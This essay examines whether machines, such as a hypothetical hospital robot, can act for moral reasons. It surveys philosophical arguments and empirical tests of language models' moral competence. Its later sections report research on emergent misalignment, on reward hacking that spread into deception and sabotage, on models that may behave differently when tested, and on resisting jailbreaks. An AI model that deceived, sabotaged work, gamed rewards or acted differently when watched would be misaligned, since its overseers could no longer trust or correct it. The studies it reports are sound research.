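- get from the reasons to the verdict, and from the verdict to the reasons;
- do the same for similar cases in which the reasons are slightly different.

A robot could behave faultlessly in Eleanor's way by radioing a senior nurse before every decision and doing whatever she told it. As long as she was always right and always in range, it would never make a mistake, but it would still have to ask about the hearing aid after she had explained about the tablets. Hills thinks understanding makes people more reliable, and that they need it to justify themselves to others and to act with full moral worth. If we assume the robot's conduct is faultless, it is already reliable, but that doesn't mean it can justify itself or act with full moral worth.

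Everything on Hills's list would show in what someone says or does, so the list alone doesn't exclude machines. If a robot explains the bedside rule well and extends it to hearing aids unprompted, anyone who wants to exclude it has to name something it lacks that isn't on the list.

### Machines that cannot act for reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser try to say what else in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), which is about weapons that choose their own targets. One of their arguments appears in numbered form in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015):

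1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if someone can reduce moral judgement to an exhaustive list of principles.
2. Nobody can do this, because any such list will give wrong answers in some cases.
3. So a machine can't exercise moral judgement.

John Danaher, the philosopher who writes the blog, replies that engineers can let a machine derive its own principles from examples instead of giving it a list of them. That reply looks more plausible now than it did in 2015. In any case, a robot that never acted wrongly would have avoided the problem somehow.

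Their other argument allows that the machine behaves well. As *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* summarises it, deploying these weapons would be impermissible even if they made moral decisions just as good as people's. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Whoever decides to kill someone in war ought to act for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason takes attitudes such as beliefs and desires, or at least the attitude of taking some fact to count in favour of the act.
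3. Machines have no such attitudes.
4. So a machine can't kill for the right reasons, however well it chooses its targets.
5. So there is a moral objection to letting it choose them.

Purves and his co-authors support the first step with the example of a sociopathic soldier. He takes no pleasure in killing and obeys his orders, but he never sees the harm an act would do to somebody as a reason against it. They expect us to feel uneasy about sending him to war, and think we should feel the same about the machine. But some of that unease is surely about what he would do if his orders changed. We would feel much less of it if we stipulated that he would still behave impeccably.

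Real soldiers also have mixed motives. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) argues that a weapon that can't act for a wrong reason is preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. Danaher adds a hypothetical example in which a soldier with sound moral judgement picks the wrong target 20% of the time and a machine with none does so 5% of the time. Over 1,000 decisions, using the soldier would lead to 150 more wrongful attacks. Purves and his co-authors don't want an absolute ban, and accept that a large enough moral advantage could outweigh their objection. Whether the attacker acts for the right reasons would then decide the matter only when the machine was not much better than the soldier.

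### Moral zombies

Philosophers of mind use "zombie" for an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but experiences nothing. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines zombies that give to charity and betray their friends without ever feeling sympathy or guilt. Algorithms, she argues, are already something like this. Her argument goes from feeling to reasons:

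1. A moral reason is something that matters to whoever acts on it.
2. Nothing matters to a being that can't feel.
3. Zombies and algorithms can't feel.
4. So they can't act for moral reasons, and they aren't moral agents.

In Véliz's example, a robot sees a woman struggling with her groceries and offers to carry them. A person would have a reason to help, but according to Véliz the robot has only an instruction. It doesn't want to ease the woman's arms, and it doesn't know what aching arms feel like.

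Véliz makes a prediction about conduct as well, which is that no machine without sentience will be able to identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately. She is disagreeing with a classification by the philosopher James Moor, which Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, describes. Moor distinguishes

- ethical impact agents, whose actions have ethical effects, such as the robot camel jockeys in Qatar that reduced the use of boys as slaves;
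- implicit ethical agents, whose design makes them act ethically, such as cash machines that pay out the right amount;
- explicit ethical agents, which represent ethical considerations and act on them;
- full ethical agents, which can also justify their judgements, as people with consciousness and free will can.

Véliz thinks only a full ethical agent could be an explicit one. If a robot without feelings behaved faultlessly, her prediction would be false, but this would not affect her argument about reasons.

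That argument depends on its second step, which Kant gives some grounds to doubt. He describes a man so overwhelmed by grief that other people's troubles no longer move him, but who helps them anyway because he ought to. Kant thinks such an act has moral worth. The man is conscious, so he isn't a counterexample to Véliz, but if the worth of his act comes from something other than sympathy, she needs to explain what feeling contributes. Véliz also says that we can only programme an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. But a zombie would change its mind on hearing a good argument, just as a person would. Anyone who denies that this is persuasion seems to assume that persuasion requires experience, which is the point in dispute.

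In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, a doctoral thesis that Véliz and Hills supervised, Semler (2025) argues that moral agency doesn't require consciousness. But Semler agrees with Véliz about existing systems, arguing that they lack the mental states needed for intentional action and show only a minimal level of moral competence.

### Acting from justice

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that even a being that felt nothing could have a sense of justice. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls's view that people count as full members of society because they have two capacities, one for a sense of justice and one for a conception of their own good. Rawls defines the first as the capacity to understand and apply principles of justice, and to act from them rather than merely in accordance with them. A machine could presumably show in an examination that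 it understood the principles and could apply them. Acting from them is harder, because it takes more than behaving in accordance with them, which is all the shopkeeper does.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar explain that Rawls needed the distinction to rule out citizens who keep to fair terms while it suits them but would defect as soon as they had the power. Such citizens are a problem because their good conduct is fragile, not because they lack some feeling. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar therefore take acting from a principle to mean keeping to it across the whole range of circumstances, including those in which breaking it would be advantageous. On this reading, the shopkeeper falls short because he would overcharge the child if it were good for business.

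A robot could meet this standard, and engineers could test it more thoroughly than anyone can test a person. They might put it through simulated votes, sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority, and see whether it stays fair. Kant thought people could never be certain even of their own motives, so it would be unreasonable to demand certainty about a machine's. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar mention, however, that a system may notice the test and behave differently in it. They don't believe that current systems have either capacity, and think future ones will acquire them only if someone deliberately designs them to.

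### A table of right answers

If acting from a principle depends only on what an agent would do in every circumstance, then a very stupid machine could act from one. Ned Block described such a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Its memory holds every sensible conversation of up to an hour. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and types out the next line. Block thought the machine had the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence in its replies belonged to the people who wrote them.

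A moral version would store a row for every situation the hospital robot could encounter. A panel of wise people would have filled in each row with the right act and a good reply to any question about it. Nobody could build this table. If 300 yes-or-no facts describe a bedside, it needs $2^{300}$ rows, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But Block's argument requires only that such a machine is conceivable.

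The table robot would leave the tablets alone whether or not anyone was watching, and would give an excellent explanation. It would seem to satisfy Hills's list, and it would stay fair even when unfairness was advantageous. But it only looks up a row in a table. Searle's Chinese room was aimed at every program, whereas Block's example leaves open that a machine that worked out its answers would understand them.

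Tampering with the table makes clearer what it lacks. Suppose a technician edits one row so that the robot takes a particular confused patient's tablets, but leaves the row about her hearing aid unchanged. A nurse who stopped caring whether confused patients need their things would probably change how she treated both, because the same consideration lies behind both judgements. Only the panel lies behind the two rows. So a purely behavioural standard misses something even if it covers every possible situation, and finding what it misses requires asking how the system produces its conduct. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar go some way towards this when they suggest that researchers might intervene on a model's internal activity to see whether the principles of justice produce its conduct. That test would exclude the table, but their test of robustness would pass it.

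A behaviourist can reply that real machines have limited memories, so a machine that behaves well in a huge range of unfamiliar cases must be generating its answers from something more compact than a list of them. That seems right, and it makes good conduct decent evidence that the answers share a basis. But that basis might be the wrong one; for example, a robot could leave both the tablets and the hearing aid because it expects complaints.

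### Morality without minds

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders would call this search for something behind the conduct unnecessary. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they call a system an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without being prompted, and can change the rules by which it does so. Such an agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. Whether a system meets these conditions depends on which features an observer chooses to consider, and because these need not include mental states, they call the result "mind-less morality".

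Floridi and Sanders compare machines to search-and-rescue dogs, which save lives but think they are playing a game. Nobody holds the dogs responsible, but Floridi and Sanders still count them as moral agents because the dogs are the source of the good they do. A machine can likewise be the source of harm, and people can respond by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it.

Véliz objects that tornadoes also operate without human help. This works against independence as a criterion but not against the whole definition, since a tornado doesn't revise its own rules. A better objection is that Floridi and Sanders answer a different question. Their definition clearly makes the hospital robot a moral agent, but it doesn't help us decide whether the robot left the tablets for the right reason.

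Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe think much of this dispute can't be settled, because the two sides mean different things by "moral agent". In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (2020), they propose asking instead how far, and in what ways, people should include machines in practices that normally assume moral agency. A hospital would then have to decide whether the robot may refuse an instruction, or whether its report can count against a nurse in a disciplinary hearing. These questions are more useful to a hospital, but the answer to the second may well depend on whether the robot understands what it is reporting, which could bring back the question of whether it is really a moral agent. Véliz finds it unsatisfying to drop that question, since the answer affects who must take responsibility for what machines do.

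In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2020), Danaher defends ethical behaviourism, a view about moral status, meaning whether a robot matters morally for its own sake. He argues that if a robot consistently behaves like beings that we agree have moral status, we should grant it the same status. We can't observe anyone's inner life directly, so behaviour is the best evidence we have about people and animals too. Extended to competence, his argument would imply that if a robot consistently acts and answers like a morally competent nurse, we should treat it as competent.

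The extension is weaker than the original because the risks are different. If people wrongly deny that a robot has moral status, they may treat it cruelly, which is a reason to accept fairly limited evidence of that status. If they wrongly decide that it is competent, they may leave a confused patient alone with it, which is a reason to demand more evidence, including evidence about how the robot works. Engineers can examine a robot's workings in a way that nobody can examine a nurse's.

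### Criteria and tests for deployment

Hospitals may have to decide before philosophers agree. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, assumes that language models have no moral agency or understanding, and asks what they should be able to do before anyone gives them morally significant work. The paper proposes ten criteria, which might apply to the hospital robot like this:

| Criterion | What the robot would have to do |
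|---|---|
| Moral concordance | Act in ways that fit widely accepted moral principles |
| Context sensitivity | Notice that this patient nods at everything |
| Normative integrity | Keep to the same values on every ward |
| Metaethical awareness | Acknowledge reasonable disagreement |
| Systemic resilience | Resist a visitor who tries to trick it into fetching the tablets |
| Trustworthiness | Earn people's reliance through its record on the other criteria |
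| Corrigibility | Change when people correct it |
| Partial transparency | Give a usable account of its decisions |
| Functional autonomy | Complete its rounds without constant supervision |
| Moral imagination | Handle new problems well, and criticise bad norms |

Brophy expects critics to call this "moral fakery" and accepts the comparison with an actor who plays a virtuous person, provided the actor reliably does what a virtuous person would do. This attitude is sensible for deployment, but the criteria for judging a model's answers can conflict. Brophy worries that a model trained on texts from before the American Civil War might condemn Huck for helping Jim, and wants it to have the imagination to approve. But judges from the same period would have given that approval a lower score for moral concordance.

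Partial transparency is more troubling. Brophy allows "sound confabulation", in which a system explains a decision afterwards in a way that justifies it well but may not reflect what caused it. Brophy points out that people often do this too. But a nurse who asks the robot why it left the tablets may want to know what it will do with the next patient, and even a good justification gives her little help with that if it had nothing to do with the robot's decision.

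A moral Turing test is one way to measure moral concordance. Alan Turing's original test asks judges to tell a person from a machine by conversing with both in text. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser considered several moral versions in *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000). The simplest restricts the conversation to morality. They worried that this puts too much weight on explaining oneself, since someone can act well and explain it badly. Another version gives the judges descriptions of what a person and a machine did. The machine might then give itself away by behaving too well, so in a third version the judges say which of the two is less moral, and the machine passes if they don't pick it more often than the person. A machine that passes might still occasionally do something dreadful, as people do, and Allen and his co-authors doubted that we should accept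 this from machines.

Researchers have since had people rate the moral answers of language models. In *Against the Moral Turing Test* (2016), Arnold and Scheutz object to the whole approach because it rests on imitation. A machine can pass by deceiving the judges, or with poor reasoning that happens to produce acceptable answers. The test also doesn't reward a machine for doing better than people, because matching them is enough to pass. Arnold and Scheutz would rather have designers verify that a robot's reasoning is open to inspection and reliably determines what it does. Sound confabulation would fail this requirement, and so would the table robot, which would pass every version of the test. Verifying a large neural network's reasoning is much harder than verifying reasoning based on the explicit norms Arnold and Scheutz favour, which is partly why Brophy accepts a weaker standard.

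### Acceptability, credit and answerability

Some of these disagreements arise because people confuse three questions about the same act. If the robot leaves a cup of tablets on a tray, people can ask whether that was acceptable, whether the robot deserves credit, and who will be accountable if something goes wrong.

A robot acts acceptably if its conduct is faultless, whatever its reasons. Likewise, we can say that it should have left the tablets where they were without knowing why it moved them. Sharkey reports that the researchers Susan and Michael Anderson distinguish performing the morally correct action from being morally responsible, which they think requires intentions and free will.

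Semler argues that a thing has to be an agent of some kind even to act wrongly. If a gust of wind destroys a house, it hasn't wronged the owner. Semler also argues that people shouldn't delegate moral decisions to existing AI systems, even accurate and reliable ones, because this turns what should be a moral action into mere behaviour. That seems too strong as a general rule. A locked medicine cabinet also prevents theft without making a moral decision, and nobody thinks this makes the ward worse. The argument is more persuasive for decisions that patients want a person to make, such as whether to override a refusal of treatment.

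Reasons do matter when deciding whether a robot deserves credit or blame. The shopkeeper's price was fair but earned him no moral credit, and the table robot deserves none either, though its panel might. If Véliz is right, no machine without feelings could deserve credit, whereas Howells-Whitaker and Lazar leave room for a future machine to deserve it. Blame can also serve a purpose without being deserved. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will sometimes make mistakes, so they need to respond appropriately when people blame them. A hospital robot that changed its behaviour when blamed would be useful for the same reason.

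Suppose a robot tells a nurse, "Bed four has had her tablets", and the nurse withholds the next dose. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that the robot hasn't told her anything in the full sense, because machines can't make assertions. Following Brandom, they think that whoever asserts something takes responsibility for defending it, and they also think that nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does. They conclude that a machine's output gives people a reason to believe something only if a human being vouches for it, and they call the resulting problem the testimony gap.

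Sparrow and Flenady argue, in part, that meaning what one says involves acting on it. Brandom's example is a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to leave. Sparrow and Flenady think ChatGPT is in a similar position, because it can say what follows from a light's being red but can't stop at a red light. This is less of a problem for the hospital robot, which can say that the tablets must stay and then leave them. The problem of responsibility remains, and Sparrow and Flenady trace it to machines' bodies, which aren't expressive enough for anyone to distinguish real remorse from a show of it. They admit that this explanation is controversial, but say their argument needs only the widely shared conclusion that machines aren't full moral agents. If Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are right, that conclusion may not hold for every future machine.

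Sparrow and Flenady don't deny that people can learn from machines, as they can from a thermometer. Someone with sound judgement who has watched a machine work reliably for a long time may be entitled to vouch for it, even without knowing how it works. That person then has to answer for its output, and saying "the machine said so" is an excuse that doesn't justify it. A faultless robot would be easy to vouch for. If a patient's daughter asked why it had left the tablets, the ward sister could cite its record and give a good reason of her own for leaving them. But she couldn't honestly say this was the robot's reason unless somebody had checked.

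## What tests and training experiments on current models show

Researchers have started to test whether the reasons large language models give are connected to the answers they reach. The tests use written questions and simulated jobs rather than hospital robots. But a hospital robot built today would probably use a language model to make decisions, so the results matter for it too.

Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, argue for better tests in *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (*Nature*, February 2026). They distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them based on morally relevant considerations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the two terms to Noam Chomsky's distinction between what speakers know of their language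 and how they use it. Linguists usually invoke competence to explain performance, but the worry with language models is that they may perform well without competence.

Haas and colleagues call one obstacle the facsimile problem. A model may have read the standard test questions, the experts' answers and the commentary on both, so a good answer could come from reasoning about the case or from reproducing text about it. Co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, described their remedies to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service. The first is to ask adversarial questions, which models have not seen before and cannot answer by guessing what the questioner wants to hear. The paper's example involves artificial insemination that makes a man his own child's half-brother, as happens if the man's father donates the sperm. A model that relied on surface resemblance might condemn this as incest,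 although no relatives have had sex.

Tests of this kind can expose a lack of competence. To find evidence of competence, researchers can vary the details of a case and see which ones change the verdict. For example, lying to one's spouse becomes acceptable if the lie protects a surprise party, but the day of the week makes no difference. At the bedside, the verdict should change if the pharmacy recalls the tablets, but not if they come in a blue cup. Haas and colleagues also want researchers to repeat each case in different words and formats, since models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended. They also point out that morality varies between cultures, a difficulty that better tests can't remove. May doesn't think current systems have moral competence, but he thinks future ones might.

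### Ratings of moral answers

Much of the enthusiasm about machine morality comes from studies in which people compared a model's answers with a person's. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues had GPT-4 and 68 philosophy students explain why ten acts were or were not wrong. One act was robbing a passer-by at gunpoint to pay for drugs. The researchers picked the best student answers and showed each beside GPT-4's to 286 American adults, without saying that a computer had written one of them. The adults rated GPT-4's answers higher on almost every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. When told that one answer in each pair came from a computer, they identified it more often than chance, possibly because the computer's answers seemed better.

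Dillion and colleagues (2025) gave the newer GPT-4o a harder test. Americans rated its advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that of The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah writes the column (Scientific American, *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*).

Both studies measure how good the answers seem to a reader. GPT-4 wrote that the robber violated the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy", which sounds more polished than the student's remark that he hurt an innocent man. But the judges could not tell whether the right to safety influenced GPT-4's verdict.

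### Noticing what matters

Moral vignettes, the usual test questions, also make the model's task easier. They leave out irrelevant details such as the weather, use morally loaded words such as "steal", and end by asking what to do. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) ran one experiment with published vignettes like these and another without these aids.

In the first, six models and a group of lay people responded to 12 vignettes. Each respondent had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what else it would help to know. Another 590 people then compared the responses in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any of the five tasks. GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did significantly better at identifying relevant features. The differences were modest. The estimate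 for GPT-4o implies that judges would prefer its list to a person's about 58% of the time.

For the second experiment, the researchers took 12 unpublished stories, removed morally loaded language and hid the relevant features among irrelevant details. This time, three of the six models did worse than lay people at identifying those features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with a preference rate of about 41%, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as the lay people. None of the six did significantly worse than lay people at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion.

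This matters at the bedside, where nobody points out that the patient's silence is the important fact. But the experiment doesn't show that people in general notice more than models. The researchers chose the best of several human responses to each vignette, and different judges, mostly British instead of North American, assessed the second set. Professional philosophers, added in the second experiment, did no better than lay people on any task. Either training in ethics doesn't help with such cases, or lay judges comparing short answers can't detect its benefit. If the judges can't detect it, their ratings may also miss differences between people and models.

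The sharpest reply to the pessimists comes partly from one of them, Lazar, who worked on these experiments and thinks the best models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. Lazar and a co-author returned to a benchmark that *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) introduced as a way to tell coherent moral reasoning from surface compliance. The benchmark consists of moral dilemmas, each with a list of 10 to 30 points that philosophers thought a good analysis should include. Models' answers typically covered 60% to 75% of these points.

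Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, object that the philosophers and the models had different tasks. The philosophers wrote checklists, while the models wrote essays, and a good essay doesn't mention everything. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to write checklists too, the results changed:

| Model | Share of the philosophers' points in its essay | Share in its checklist |
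|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

They also found that 44% of the philosophers' checklists broke the benchmark's rule that points should be general. Rewriting them to fit the rule raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average. In a comparison covering 11 models, points that appeared only in the models' checklists outnumbered those that appeared only in the philosophers' by more than two to one.

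The last two rows of the table suggest caution. Llama 3.2 3B is very small, and the slightly larger Llama 3.1 8B outscored Gemini 2.5 Pro. Writing a checklist may therefore require little more than knowing what people usually raise about such dilemmas, and a long list will cover many points. Zhu and Lazar accept that checklists mainly show knowledge, and that organising it into a sound answer is a further ability. A robot that could list "capacity to object" among twenty considerations might still fail to notice that this patient had stopped following the conversation while it was clearing a tray.

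Researchers have paid less attention to whether models notice things in the world, which understood reference requires. Zhu and Lazar cite EgoNormia, a 2025 test in which models watched videos filmed from a participant's point of view and judged what it would be appropriate to do. The best models then available did far worse than people. Newer models may do better, but high scores on written dilemmas wouldn't establish that.

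### Changes that should make no difference

A system that responds to moral considerations shouldn't change its verdict when only the wording changes. Oh and Demberg (2025) tested this in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* by having models choose which of two groups would die in a scenario where a self-driving car's brakes had failed. An earlier study by Takemoto had reported that models shared human preferences, such as saving more people.

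Part of that result came from how Takemoto built the questions. When the options differed in the number of people at risk, the one that counted as favouring the larger group was "Case 1" three times as often as "Case 2", so a model that always answered "Case 1" would have appeared to favour larger groups. Llama 2 7B did favour one label, and when Oh and Demberg renamed the options "(A)" and "(B)", it nearly always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer.

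Oh and Demberg balanced the questions and gave each one to four open models in 16 versions that varied details such as labels, order and punctuation. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same answer to all 16 versions for 12.61% of the questions, and the smallest, Llama 2 7B, did so for none. Oh and Demberg conclude that the models are not capable of moral reasoning in dilemmas.

Llama 3.1 70B changed its answer in 16% of comparisons on average when the two groups differed only in species, and in 22% when they differed only in number. It changed its answer in 70% when they differed only in sex. But the victims' sex shouldn't matter, and someone who believed that and still had to choose would have no reason to choose consistently. Oh and Demberg report that models were highly accurate when one option killed people and the other spared them. So these models were most stable where most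 people would see a clear moral difference. The 22% is still a poor result, since many people would say that saving more lives matters whatever the options are called.

These models are old, but *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* covers more recent families, including GPT-4o, o1, Claude and Gemini, and compares their preferences in such cases with human ones. Wording also affects models' answers to questions that aren't about cars. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports a study in which models favoured inaction and tended to say "no" more often than "yes", even when the question was logically the same. A robot with that tendency might answer "no" both to "Should I take the tablets?" and to "Should I leave them?"

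### Coherence in simulated jobs

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) gave nine newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more demanding test in three simulated jobs. Each model had to make a single decision by using a tool or holding back.

| Job | The choice | What gets more serious over five levels |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring a chemical plant | Stop a leak without the manager's approval, or wait | The harm the spill would do |
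| Technical support | Recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, or not | Its price |
| Helping a bank's new customer | State what data the bank collects, or send a link to the policy | How sensitive the data are |

Libert and colleagues don't say which choice is right. They ask whether a model's choices are coherent enough to express any view at all, and measure four things:

- **stability**: the model chooses alike when only the wording changes;
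- **monotonicity**: as the stakes rise, its choices move in one direction or stay put;
- **decisiveness**: it doesn't choose as if by tossing a coin;
- **Pareto viability**: once everyone affected wants the same option and the relevant authority permits it, the model chooses that option.

They wrote five versions of each case at each level and ran the undecided cases 100 times per version. If $\bar p_j$ is the share of runs at level $j$ in which the model acts, averaged over the five wordings, then decisiveness across the $J$ levels is

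$$D = 1 - \frac{4}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\bar p_j(1-\bar p_j)$$

One of the four measures is 1 if the model always or never acts at each level, and 0 if it acts half the time. Another, Pareto viability, is $P = 2c - 1$, where $c$ is the share of settled cases in which the model chooses the agreed option. The overall score is the fourth root of the product of all four measures, so a score of 0 on any of them makes it 0. A machine that never acted would be perfectly stable, monotonic and decisive, but it would get only half the settled cases right, so its $P$ and its overall score would be 0.

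No model did well in all three jobs. Average scores ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6, and success in one job didn't predict success in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 0.99 at the chemical plant and 0.21 at the bank. Wording affected Claude Sonnet 4.6 the most. At one level of one job, how often it acted differed by 99 percentage points between two versions with the same morally relevant facts. The largest such gap exceeded 50 points for eight of the nine models.

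Models failed in different ways. At the bank, Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always told the customer what the policy contained, even after the legal team had warned that the internal documents were wrong and the customer had asked for the link instead. It applied a firm rule even when the situation needed an exception, much like a robot that left the contaminated batch on the tray. GPT-5.4 handled every settled case at the bank correctly but was inconsistent in the unsettled ones.

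Libert and colleagues conclude that such agents may not be the kind of thing that can be aligned with human values. Three scripted scenarios can't support such a general claim. They didn't run the test on people, whose decisions also change with wording, and they chose dilemmas in which both options are defensible. Some models were consistent when the wrong was clearer. In a separate check with an older scenario about insider trading, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused to trade illegally at every randomness setting. DeepSeek V3.1 traded illegally in 5.3% of runs at the lowest setting and 53.3% at a higher one.

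The decisiveness score can also be misleadingly low for a model whose choices are completely predictable from the wording. If a model always acts under two of the five wordings and never under the other three, its average is 0.4, so $D = 1 - 4(0.4)(0.6) = 0.04$. Six models scored below 0.2 at the bank, and Libert and colleagues infer that the same prompt produced opposite choices about half the time. Some of those models may instead have responded consistently to irrelevant words, which is no better morally but calls for a different remedy.

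A high score would not have shown moral competence in Haas and colleagues' sense either. A robot that took away confused patients' tablets every time, unless everyone concerned wanted them left, could score 1. Libert and colleagues accept this and call coherence a minimum requirement. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, so the scores are weak evidence about the best current systems.

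### Reflecting values and applying norms

Many evaluations don't test a model's reasons. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object in *Beyond Verdicts* that most evaluations focus on whether a model's verdicts match people's. Kilov and colleagues compare matching verdicts to predicting people's answers in arithmetic. A system that did this perfectly would also predict their mistakes, such as those caused by believing that division always makes a number smaller.

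Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*, make the difference precise. What they call the value problem is to predict, for a moral question $q$ and a population $\pi$, how that population's judgements $j$ would be distributed:

$$P(j \mid q, \pi)$$

Delphi, a system trained on crowd workers' verdicts, was an attempt to reproduce human moral judgements. The norm problem is to produce, for a given question and moral theory, a judgement and a justification that validly derives it from the theory's principles and the relevant features of the case. A model can reproduce human judgements without solving the norm problem, and vice versa. Kierans and colleagues give the example of a questionnaire that shows how much someone cares about harm. A utilitarian, who adds up harms across everyone affected, and a Kantian, who refuses to use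 a person merely as a means, may both care a great deal and still disagree about what to do.

The definition covers much of what "inference from a norm" means in this subject. But it doesn't require the justification to have produced the judgement, so a model could reach its verdict by habit and derive it from the theory afterwards.

*Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) is a first attempt by the same researchers to test models on the norm problem. They took arguments from encyclopedia articles on three moral theories, gave twelve models either the premises or the conclusion, and asked for the other part. One argument concludes that pleasure isn't the only thing that matters. Its premises are that if pleasure were all that mattered, it would be irrational to refuse a machine that guaranteed it, and that refusing is not irrational. The models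 scored between 0.39 and 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, which combined how many of a model's claims were correct with how many of the expected claims it found.

Much of the shortfall came from the format. Models listed too many conclusions, or split one expected claim into two correct halves and got no credit for either. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to find, its score on those questions rose from 0.51 to 0.66. The researchers had no human scores for comparison, and the grading model agreed only moderately with a human grader.

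When the researchers removed the source text from some questions, the models did about as well or better, because they already knew these arguments. The benchmark therefore leaves the facsimile problem open, since it can't show whether the models can construct a moral argument they haven't seen before, as the robot would have to do at the bedside.

### Training on conduct and training on reasons

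Tests of finished models can't show which kind of record their knowledge came from, because their training text mixes conduct, sanctions, verdicts and reasons. Training experiments can separate these to some extent, since researchers decide what the training text includes.

OpenAI's method of deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues described in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), teaches a model the text of a policy as well as examples of compliance. It works roughly like this:

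1. A model reads the relevant part of a written safety policy along with a user's request, and reasons from the policy to an answer.
2. A second model, which also has the policy, discards poor answers.
3. The researchers train the model on the remaining reasoning and answers with the policy text taken out of the request, so that it has to learn to recall the policy itself.
4. In a final stage of training, a grader with access to the policy rewards good answers.

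In earlier methods, people or models used such policies to label examples, and the model being trained had to work out the rule from the labels. Guan and colleagues found that their models resisted more attempts to trick them into harmful answers than GPT-4o did, and refused fewer harmless requests. The training also helped against attempts in languages and codes it had not covered. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of teaching reasons instead of examples, because the newer models also reasoned at length before answering. And a policy can be a list of requirements with few reasons behind them. A model could learn the rule "do not remove medicine from the bedside" without learning that it protects the patient.

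In the opposite kind of experiment, researchers train a model on bad conduct. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users code with security holes without telling them. The examples contained nothing about ethics. Afterwards, when asked unrelated questions, the model sometimes said that machines should enslave people, or gave dangerous advice. It did this about 20% of the time on a selected set of eight questions.

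Betley and colleagues also trained a version on the same kind of insecure code, but with users requesting it for a computer security class. This version did not become broadly malicious. Although the conduct was the same, the legitimate reason for it changed what the model learned.

Inoculation prompting tries to limit what a model learns from a behaviour in its training data by adding an instruction that requests or permits that behaviour. Daniel Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on replies that were both in Spanish and in capital letters, with an added instruction to speak Spanish. Without the instruction, the trained model mostly wrote English in capitals, because the instruction had already accounted for the Spanish during training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere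 found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive people and sabotage other work. When the training prompts said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated almost every time, but its wider misconduct fell by 75% to 90%.

These results count against the view that conduct alone is enough to teach a learner what to do next. Training on the same insecure code taught models either malice or how to write teaching examples. In the lift example, a log entry in which the porter pushes in could teach a robot either that he is selfish or that he had an emergency, depending on which explanation the rest of the record supports.

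These results don't show that the model understood the reasons, because a system trained only to predict text would behave in much the same way. If a request for teaching examples already makes insecure code likely, the code is little evidence about the writer's character, and a text predictor needs less adjustment to produce it. Leibo and colleagues, who explain appropriate behaviour as the completion of culturally learned patterns, could accept this. Reasons indicate which cases belong together, so a learner that uses them will generalise better.

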